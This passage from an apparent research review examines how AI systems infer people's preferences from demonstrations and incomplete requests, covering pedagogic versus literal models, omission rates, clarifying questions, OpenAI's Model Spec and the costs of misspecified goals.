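$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is the best possible response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ cannot do better with that human.
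2. $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with the literal robot, because that is what Milli and Dragan require of a pedagogic human.
3. $R_1$ is the best possible response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ cannot do better with that human.

A literal robot paired with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with someone who isn't teaching.

The theorem gives the order of the payoffs but not the size of the gaps between them. As an invented example, suppose the four payoffs are 3, 4, 5 and 10. If half of all people teach, the pedagogic robot averages 6.5 and the literal robot 4.5. A cautious designer might still choose the literal robot, because its worst payoff is 4 rather than 3. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how many people teach and how well they do it.

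### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, so the robot had eight possible sets of values to choose between. One group only had to earn points. The other group also knew that someone would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive the watcher's points as a bonus. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times.

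As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better when both robots were paired with people who were trying to teach, where the theory predicts the opposite. This difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the pedagogic robot showed no advantage even in the conditions designed for it.

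The pedagogic robot's model of people was good by the usual standards, and earlier researchers had tuned it to these same demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal robot. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in some way that hurt the pedagogic robot's performance.

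One departure was that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating a population with this mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%, so the mixture explains only part of its poor performance with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to departures that nobody has identified. A model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and not teaching predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's inferences.

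The theorem covers any interaction with a shared payoff, including conversation, but the data come from people walking across a grid, so applying the result to speech is an inference. Someone can walk to a goal without thinking about who is watching, whereas people who write to a booking agent nearly always want it to learn something. These writers may differ mainly in whether they want it to learn about today's flight or about their tastes.

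The word "literal" also means something different in the two studies. Sumers and colleagues' literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of a message, while Milli and Dragan's literal robot reasons about what the person wants. The robot's closest counterpart in the mushroom study is the pragmatic listener that always assumes one choice, because that listener treats a message as advice about the visible patch only. In that study, the listener that made the stronger assumption of four choices earned more, 0.91 against 0.83, so the two experiments don't support a single conclusion about how much teaching to assume.

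### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan also showed that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse at revealing what they want. Their example is abstract, but it is easier to follow as a story about flights. Suppose an agent has nine past requests. Of three thrifty customers, two asked for the cheapest flight and one for a morning flight. Of six hurried customers, two asked for a morning flight and four for a non-stop one. Two models assign these probabilities to each request:

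| Request | Thrifty customer (both models) | Hurried customer, model A | Hurried customer, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Non-stop | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. The combined probability of the nine requests under model A is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, or about 0.0033, which is four times the probability under model B.

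Now the agent has to work backwards from each request to the customer, and assumes that the two kinds are equally common. "Cheapest" and "non-stop" identify the customer under either model, so only the three morning requests make a difference. Model A gives each of these customers a 50% chance of being hurried, so the probability it assigns to the three correct answers is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model B puts the chance at two thirds, which gives $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$. The worse predictor is the better guide to what these customers want. (Milli and Dragan's paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the last product, which would reverse the result.)

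Model B does better because the agent starts with the wrong proportions of hurried and thrifty customers. Hurried customers are twice as common as thrifty ones in these data, and model B's error happens to compensate for the agent's wrong assumption. If the agent started with the true proportions, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. The example therefore shows that correcting one part of a learner can make its inferences worse while another part remains wrong. It doesn't show that an accurate model of speakers is harmful in itself.

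Lin and colleagues' program and Sumers and colleagues' listeners both assumed at the start that every set of preferences was equally likely. This assumption suited the flight game, where the researchers had drawn the preferences that way. Lin and colleagues note that real customers mostly prefer cheaper flights, so the assumption would be wrong outside the game.

### Learning from free speech with language models

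Lin and colleagues compared each request with a fixed list of short phrases, and the guides in the mushroom experiment could only choose from menus. Language models have made both restrictions unnecessary. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system that adds and removes possible goals during a conversation. The paper rejects the usual assumption that people are noisily rational as too simple, since they can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) likewise uses a language model to propose goals and drop those that no longer seem likely.

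*Where and What* (2026) keeps the older formula but uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. To recommend a product, the system uses the model to simulate customers who want each item, and estimates how likely they would be to say what the real customer said. The assumptions about speakers are then inside the language model, where they are harder to inspect. If the simulated customers mention price more reliably than real ones do, the system will infer too much from requests that don't mention it.

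Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, explicitly assume that if someone explains a choice without mentioning a feature, that feature was irrelevant to the choice. If a customer prefers a JetBlue flight at $200 to a Delta flight at $300 and gives the airline as the reason, the program adds an invented example in which the prices are swapped and the customer still chooses JetBlue. This example is correct if the customer would pay $100 more to fly JetBlue, but wrong if the lower price influenced the choice and the customer didn't think to mention it.

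Peng and colleagues tested the method on real descriptions from Lin and colleagues' game, using GPT-4 to pick out the features that each customer mentioned. It learned customers' preferences from fewer examples than a method that used only their choices. The omission rule only requires an omitted feature to be too weak to reverse the particular choice, so it could help even though about six of the eight features mattered to a typical customer and most omitted features were not strictly irrelevant. Peng and colleagues rejected a stronger version in which an unmentioned feature never matters. Their method also learned from separate comparisons of each feature, so the omission rule can't be credited with all of the improvement.

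In a further test, 36 people judged mushrooms according to values they had been given. The method again did better, especially when few features mattered. The rule should work best in that case, because most of what people leave out is then irrelevant.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) make a different assumption about omissions. Their modelled speaker plans what both partners should do and then mentions a random selection of the important steps, so an unmentioned step may still be part of the plan. In one puzzle, a player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the goal, and the assistant correctly fetches both.

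Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured what share of each assistant's help was correct. In the key puzzles, their assistant scored 97%, against 58% and 65% for two versions that took instructions literally. In simulated household tasks, it scored 87% against 64%. A hundred people who judged the key puzzles averaged 83%. However, the researchers designed all 55 problems and wrote the instructions themselves, inspired by what people had said in exploratory studies. The results show that tolerating omissions works when speakers omit what the researchers expect. Someone would have to apply both assumptions to the same real requests to find out which suits real speakers better.

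In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), simulated learners did better with explicit, literal language, whether or not they could reason about the speaker. When speakers relied on context, learners needed to take that into account. The simulations had a small vocabulary and no human speakers, but they suggest that a learner gains more from an explicit speaker than from its own ability to infer what is left unsaid.

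Other recent work tries to improve that skill. *PragReST* (2026) describes a way to train language models to interpret an utterance by considering what the speaker would have said with a different intention. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that people rated a model's answers as more relevant and of higher quality when it was prompted to attend to implied meaning. Both approaches should help users who choose their words carefully. But when a user leaves something out by accident, a model that is better at finding implications may infer one the user didn't intend.

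### Can language models learn whom to trust?

Ideally, a program would learn how much to infer from what each person leaves out. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using two scripted speakers who told a builder which coloured blocks to stack. Each gave twelve incomplete instructions, such as "stack two blocks" without a colour. The missing detail always matched the previous stack when "Pragmatic Pia" gave the instructions, but only four times in twelve when "Literal Lisa" did. After each attempt, the builder learned what the speaker had wanted.

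The models rated their own confidence on a four-point scale. GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings differed by only 0.1 points. All three models' ratings stayed high for complete instructions from either speaker, so the lower ratings did not come from treating Lisa as unreliable in general.

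In a second version, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking therefore guaranteed about 5 points, and guessing was better only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. A builder who knew both speakers would never ask Pia a question but would ask Lisa one whenever she left something out.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
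|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 treated both speakers as if they were Pia, although it had adjusted its confidence the most, and Gemini treated both as if they were Lisa. On the incomplete instructions, always guessing the previous colour or number would earn 80 points in total, always asking would earn 120, and a builder who knew the difference between the speakers would earn 180. Human participants adapted somewhat. The half who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them.

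All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The speakers were also scripts with an unusually simple pattern of omissions, and the builder found out the right answer after every attempt. A booking agent seldom gets such clear feedback about a customer's tastes. Pia and Lisa left out information equally often, and only the meaning of their omissions differed. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, all three correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but wrongly described Lisa as leaving out more information.

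## Requests people make to deployed AI systems

Pia and Lisa were scripts, so Bila and colleagues decided what each would leave out. People who type requests to a working chatbot decide this themselves, and researchers can read some of their conversations. Other researchers delete details from a complete request and see what a model does. These experiments show how models handle missing details, but only users' own messages can show what people actually leave out.

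### What users' own messages show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied two collections of real conversations. The first, WildChat, contains chats with OpenAI's models that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. The second came from Bing Chat, a commercial service. The paper compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant.

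GPT-4o-mini labelled what each message did. A "repair" corrects a misunderstanding, as when a user explains that they wanted JavaScript and not Python. A "reformulation" makes the same request again in other words. The two labels together covered 23% of users' messages to the AI systems and 7% of messages to the human assistants. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of something they had asked in the previous half hour. (Shaikh and colleagues put repairs alone at 18%, but also write that these restarts were more common than repairs, so they may have swapped the figures for repair and reformulation.)

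In WildChat, users' attempts to fix a problem also tended to follow one another. They made up about 12% of opening messages but 30% of the messages that came right after another such attempt. Some requests are harder than others and go wrong repeatedly, so this doesn't show that one failure causes the next.

These rates also don't measure how often users leave something out. The user who wanted JavaScript probably hadn't named a language, but other users repair a conversation because the model misread a clear request or because they have changed their minds. The people in MultiWOZ also had different tasks, so the gap between 23% and 7% isn't due only to who was answering.

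Some of the messages are plainly incomplete. Shaikh and colleagues give examples such as "I need to remove a heart" and snippets of code with no question attached. They trained a program to predict from a user's first message whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something, and used it to select prompts for a test called RIFTS. The program was only modestly better than chance, though the researchers kept prompts it had predicted correctly. Because this selection favours extreme cases, RIFTS can't show how common such prompts are.

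People may be leaving more unsaid as they get used to these systems. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The later requests were more often indirect, implicit or fragmentary, and fewer contained politeness markers. The trend may partly be a change in who was writing prompts or choosing to share them.

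### When leaving a detail out makes sense

A user may also omit a detail because occasionally correcting the result is easier than always writing a full request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that typing a detail takes 10 seconds, fixing a wrong guess takes 25 seconds, and the model guesses right 80% of the time. Leaving the detail out then takes an average of 0.2 × 25 = 5 seconds, which is faster than typing it. If the model guessed right only half the time, leaving it out would take an average of 12.5 seconds, and typing it would be faster.

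This calculation doesn't depend on how much the user cares about the detail, as long as they will notice a mistake and can fix it. Someone who needs JavaScript and can't use Python may still not name the language. A program that infers indifference from the omission would therefore be wrong, and it would be wrong more often as models got better at guessing, because users would omit more of what they care about. This may partly explain the trend that Šekrst and Karlić found. The calculation changes when mistakes are expensive or hard to see, as with a non-refundable ticket, but a user who is used to making short requests may not adjust in time.

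Researchers can't use logs to tell these cases apart because logs don't record what the user wanted. If a conversation ends after one answer, the user may have been satisfied, given up, or failed to notice that something was wrong. Even when users correct the model, they reveal only the wishes they noticed it had missed.

### Writing to a machine and writing to a person

Almost all the evidence about overspecification and omission comes from people speaking to other people. To apply it to chatbots, we need to know whether people write to machines the way they speak to each other.

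*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human service agents with messages to chatbots. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness and clarity differed by only half a percent between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

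Zhang and Yu conclude that customers are blunter with chatbots than with people but give them as much information. Their example of a blunt message is "paris next month. flights hotels?", which contains the same facts as a more polite version three times as long. However, the informativeness score measured whether a message gave useful detail about the problem, and the model assigning the scores had no information about what each customer wanted, so it couldn't detect important omissions. Customers also weren't randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot, and those with complicated problems may have preferred a person.

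Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting the messages to chatbots in the style people use with human agents, to help a program trained on human conversations. The program then identified the customer's purpose 1.9% less accurately. They suspect that rewriting lost some of the meaning, so editing a message before interpreting it may remove evidence of what the customer wants.

An earlier study that Zhang and Yu describe comes closer to isolating the effect of what people believe about their listener. It compared conversations in which a chat service that combined software with human agents disclosed the human involvement with ones in which it didn't. People who knew that a human was involved wrote more words and more complex sentences, mainly to make a good impression. But longer messages don't necessarily contain more of what the listener needs, because extra courtesy alone would lengthen them.

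People seem to adapt their word choice to a chatbot much as they do to a person. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined conversations in eight languages and found that people picked up words from chatbots and from other people at similar rates, while language models copied their users far more than people copy each other. A 2021 study had found that people adapted to bots differently, but attributed this to its bots' incoherent replies. These results make it less likely that people have an entirely separate way of speaking to machines. They don't settle whether people leave out more information when talking to a chatbot, because someone can copy its vocabulary and still forget to mention details it needs.

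### How well models guess what is missing

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the instructions that developers write to set up an application. A developer building a trip adviser may specify a friendly tone but forget to say that it should remind travellers about visas. The researchers collected 20 requirements each for giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. They drew these from existing prompts and GPT-4o's suggestions, keeping only those that at least one of three human judges considered important. The researchers created the omissions themselves by stating only ten of the 20 requirements in each test prompt, then checked whether the model's answers also met the other ten.

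In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. This standard is strict, since a requirement the model met in 90% of its answers counted as a failure. Models did much better on formatting (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, than on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning about the weather. The best of the three models, o3-mini, reached 44.7% overall, and newer models can probably do better.

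A model can guess a requirement correctly without inferring anything from the developer's words. A model that mentions visas to everyone will satisfy a developer who forgot to ask for this, but it would also mention them for a developer who didn't want it to. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model relies on the prior, $P(\theta)$, and not on the evidence in the request. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose requirements that many developers would share, which favours such guesses. A user's unusual preferences are harder to guess and more important to learn.

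These defaults also change when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. Most requirements were stable, but between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. A user who had never asked for skimmable answers because the model already gave them would then have had a reason to ask.

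Models followed each instruction less reliably as the list of requirements grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. Many of the instructions that developers write are also unnecessary, which is a form of overspecification. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told, one of the study's few findings about what people actually wrote. The developers may not have known what the model would do by default, or may have wanted to guard against changes in the next update. A method that chose which requirements to state made prompts 43% shorter and somewhat more effective.

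Users can also supply the missing details over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated this by splitting complete requests into pieces and revealing them gradually. Models performed an average of 39% worse across six tasks than when they received everything at once. The researchers again decided what to hold back, so the figure doesn't measure how people build up a request. But it suggests that leaving out a detail to add later may be riskier than users realise.

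Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to unreliable models, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the ability but misunderstand what the user intends. Their method for reducing this misunderstanding recovered much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. The trained models then performed 92–100% as well with requests in pieces as with complete ones. Training can therefore largely fix the problem, at least in small models, but Chen and colleagues report that even leading models still had it in May 2026.

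### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask about the missing detail. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs. In their summary, the researchers describe language models as three times less likely than humans to do this. But this compares assistants with users, who have a different role. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in 2% of their messages.

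A bigger difference appeared in follow-up questions, which ask for more information after the user and assistant have understood each other. Users asked about 16 times as many of these as AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Instead, AI assistants gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer that covers several possibilities saves the user from answering a question, but the user then has to find the relevant part, and the assistant still lacks information about which one they meant.

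On the RIFTS benchmark, the models that Shaikh and colleagues tested scored about 23% on average. They almost always answered directly when no question was needed, but asked an appropriate question only about 2% of the time when the scoring required one. A model that never asked anything would score about 25%, since roughly a quarter of the prompts need no question. Some of the scoring is debatable. For example, the correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is scored as a clarifying question, but many users would be happier with a list of common causes.

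In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much coding agents gain by asking questions about vague requests. They took 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write vaguer versions. Agents then tried to fix each problem with the full report, with the vague one, or with the vague one plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Requiring agents to ask questions raised the number of problems they solved by up to 74% compared with the vague report alone. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. These percentages slightly overstate the benefit of asking because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full report didn't necessarily say.

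Without a requirement or an invitation to ask, the agents almost never did. In a further experiment, each agent received either a full or a vague report and could choose whether to ask. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions:

| Model | Asked nothing about a vague report: mild / strong encouragement | Asked about a full report: mild / strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|
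| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was fairly good at recognising when it needed to. Llama asked about nearly every report and Qwen about none, so neither could tell vague reports from complete ones. Unnecessary questions matter more when most reports are complete. If one report in five were vague, about 13% of the reports that Sonnet 4 asked about would already be complete, compared with about 62% for Sonnet 3.5.

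Real omissions may be harder to detect than artificial ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the vague reports they had created with reports that human reviewers had found incomplete, and the real ones contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem. Someone who writes an incomplete report often includes plenty of detail but omits one crucial fact. Removing most of the detail from a report makes the gap more obvious and probably exaggerates how much an agent gains by asking questions.

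Questions take up the user's time as well. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen about six, for a similar amount of information. Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask, 75 instead of 65, so the answers helped it succeed but didn't save it work. It tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there, such as how the software should behave. A booking agent could likewise look up luggage rules and save its questions for what only the customer knows. The simulated user was unusually patient and already had the answers, which a real customer may not have.

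The agents in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. However, more capable models don't necessarily ask questions at the right moments, and those in Bila and colleagues' block-building game did not. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect whether a programming task succeeds, then trains a model to ask about those. This is harder to do with someone's values, because there are no software tests to show that the assistant has got them right.

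### How OpenAI treats instructions

Developers have to decide how closely their models should follow a user's words. OpenAI gives its answer in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and should also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment where the instructions don't cover a situation.

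In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases users didn't anticipate, where its abilities would be most useful. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't act as though the user had decided not to send it.

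This fits OpenAI's earlier position. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI wants this because it values people's autonomy and doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone. That argument is about who should be in charge, so it would still apply if people described their wishes less informatively than Grice's maxims require.

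The Spec also has guidance for unclear requests. According to Mowshowitz, the model should try to cover the different possibilities, ask for clarification as needed, or offer safer alternatives. Covering the possibilities may produce the long answers that Shaikh and colleagues count as saying too much. The model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

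Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that new sections of the Spec cover evidence from outside the request, such as past chats and memories. If a customer has chosen the cheapest fare on ten previous trips and now asks only for "a morning flight", those earlier choices are a good reason to think that price still matters. According to Mowshowitz, under the guidance the model should use such history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. The model would then look for a cheap morning flight, but wouldn't book a cheaper evening one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the document is evidence of what the company is aiming for, not of how its models treat an incomplete request today.

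## How much each departure distorts the values inferred

When a customer sends a booking agent one message about a holiday, most of the things that could matter to them go unmentioned. Here is an example in which all the rates are invented. The message leaves out twenty features, such as a quiet room, late check-in or step-free access. Each has a 10% chance of mattering to this customer, independently of the others. Customers leave out a feature that doesn't matter to them 95% of the time. Write $q$ for the omission rate among features that do matter. For each unmentioned feature,

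$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{unmentioned}) = \frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0.9 \times 0.95}$$

Suppose the agent assumes that $q$, the rate at which customers fail to mention a feature they care about, is 5%. It then puts the chance that any one unmentioned feature matters at 0.6%. Across twenty such features, it is 89% sure ($0.994^{20}$) that the customer left out nothing important. If customers actually omit important features 40% of the time, the chance for each feature is 4.5%, and the agent should be only 40% sure. The error on each feature is less than four percentage points, so an agent that considered the features one at a time would hardly notice it.

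### Extra words and hidden options

Suppose the customer did mention a feature, such as the airline. Customers who care about the airline name it 95% of the time, and the agent thinks that indifferent customers name it 5% of the time. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that the customer cares about the airline, hearing it named raises that to 95%. But if indifferent customers actually name the airline 30% of the time, because it is a handy way to identify a flight, the probability should rise only to 76%. This error affects only the few features in the message.

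The comparison is a little unfair, because the unmentioned features started at 10% and the airline at 50%. If the airline also starts at 10%, the agent ends up at 68% when it should be at 26%. Two such errors add up to slightly more than the errors on all twenty unmentioned features. People leave out more than they say, but that alone doesn't make omission more damaging, because the damage also depends on how harmful each error is.

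Egocentric speech can mislead the agent even more than habitual redundancy. Suppose a customer is looking at two black suitcases and wants the smaller one because it is cheaper, but the agent's list contains only that suitcase. The customer asks for "the smaller one". Someone who wanted it for its size might say the same, so the phrase is no evidence that the customer likes small luggage, and an agent that started at 50% should stay there. But because the agent sees only one suitcase, it treats the size as an extra detail and, at the rates it assumed for the airline, becomes 95% sure that the customer likes small luggage.

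People rarely say "smaller" without comparing two things, so a careful agent could suspect that the customer sees a suitcase that the agent doesn't. It would have less reason to suspect this if the customer had said "the small one."

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

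They then simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, and measured how much reward a robot lost by being wrong about the available routes. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The worst type had an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst, and one case reached 24.7. In that type, the person and the robot each consider routes that the other doesn't, and only the robot knows about the best one. The robot may then see the person take the worst route the robot is considering, and infer the opposite of what the person wants.

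An agent could infer the wrong preference if it mistakenly assumes that a customer saw the same options it did. For example, a customer who wants a small suitcase sees one of 90 litres and one of 70, and orders the 70-litre one. The agent's list has suitcases of 70 and 40 litres. If it assumes that the customer chose between those two, it will infer that the customer prefers large ones. This mistake couldn't arise in Lin and colleagues' flight game, because both players saw the same three flights.

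### When one habit counts as several pieces of evidence

Suppose the same customer sends three requests, and none of them mentions a quiet room. The agent starts with even odds that the customer cares about quiet. It assumes that a customer who doesn't care is 19 times as likely to leave quiet out of a request as one who does (0.95 against 0.05). If it treats the three omissions as independent, it gets odds of 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1, that the customer doesn't care about quiet.

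But perhaps 40% of the customers who care about quiet never mention it, and the other 60% always do. Suppose 95% of those who don't care never mention it. The first silence then favors not caring by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, and the next two silences add nothing, because anyone who is silent once will be silent every time.

| Omission rate | Odds after three silences, if each is independent | Odds if people have fixed habits |
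|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,859 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 40% | 13 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

An agent that corrected either the omission rate or the assumption of independence alone would remove most of the error. Fixed habits are common in at least some tasks, such as Damen and colleagues' card games. But Lin and colleagues assume that a customer's utterances are independent given the customer's preferences, so their program would count a habit as new evidence in every round.

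Peng and colleagues' method can multiply the effect of a single omission in a different way. It invents examples for every combination of unmentioned features whose values it could swap. With six unmentioned features there are 63 combinations, and each feature appears in 32 of them. If the person forgot to mention a feature that would have changed their choice, up to about half of the invented examples could have the wrong answer.

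### Which error costs most

An error in the agent's beliefs does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose catering to a feature the customer doesn't care about does one unit of harm, perhaps by making the room slightly more expensive, and neglecting a feature they do care about does $M$ units. If the chance that a feature matters is $p$, the agent should cater to it when $pM$ is greater than $1-p$. The table applies this rule to the invented rates, with every feature starting at a 10% chance of mattering.

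| Feature | Agent's belief that it matters | Correct belief | Agent caters to it if $M$ is above | It should do so if $M$ is above | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned | 0.6% | 4.5% | 171 | 21 | 6.7 units |
| Mentioned to rule out an option the agent can't see | 68% | 10% | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 units |
| Mentioned out of habit | 68% | 26% | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 units |

Redundant words lead the agent to the wrong decision only when neglecting the feature would be about half to three times as bad as catering to it needlessly. The loss is then small, as when a customer pays a little extra to fly JetBlue. The agent's mistake about omissions changes its decision when neglect would be 21 to 171 times as bad as needless catering, as it might be if a wheelchair user arrives at a hotel with steps. The agent also has twenty chances to make this second mistake.

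On these assumptions, omission is the most harmful departure, followed by egocentric wording and then redundancy. The order of the last two is less certain. Freedman and colleagues' worst cases suggest that a mismatch between two lists can occasionally do much more harm than the table indicates, and egocentric speakers also add to the omissions.

Omission is worse when the agent is powerful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources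 to improve something in its goal.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a robot that optimizes only three of them reaches 17.3, and one that optimizes two reaches 14.1. A robot that optimizes all four plus a fifth that nobody wants reaches 17.9. In this example, omitting one attribute is only slightly worse than adding a useless one.

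The gap widens when a neglected attribute can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad if pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Including a useless attribute does limited damage here by using up resources, whereas neglecting something like a safety requirement can ruin everything else.

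### Values or lapses?

The correct beliefs in these examples depend on knowing that the omission rate is 40%. An agent can't learn this just by reading more requests. Suppose it has millions of first messages from different customers, and 89.5% of them don't mention a quiet room. This is what we would expect if 10% of customers care about quiet and omit it 40% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.895. But it is also what we would expect if 30% care and omit it about 77% of the time. If $c$ is the share of customers who care, any combination with

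$$c\,(0.95 - q) = 0.055$$

fits the records equally well. The share who care could be anything from about 6% to 100%.

These explanations have different consequences. The chance that a message leaves out nothing important is 40% if all twenty features follow the 10% pattern, but 0.3% if they all follow the 30% pattern.

Several messages from each customer would help if each omission were independent, because customers who cared about quiet would sometimes mention it. But if customers have fixed habits, their later messages leave out the same things as the first, and more messages can't show whether a customer doesn't care about quiet or cares but doesn't mention it.

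This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with the habit of leaving things out as part of the "planner". A customer with few wishes who mentions most of them can produce the same messages as one with many wishes who mentions few. The booking agent faces this ambiguity even though it already knows that people mention a feature more often when they care about it. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that if a learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible values is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

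Because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a related limit on what we can infer about someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If we know only that the person's regret becomes negligible over time, their behaviour reveals the best action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions.

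The same ambiguity occurs when people teach by showing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The paper's model multiplies the importance of each feature by the attention the person paid to it, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the two is zero. The robot therefore asks for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to the laptop.

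### Comparing the remedies

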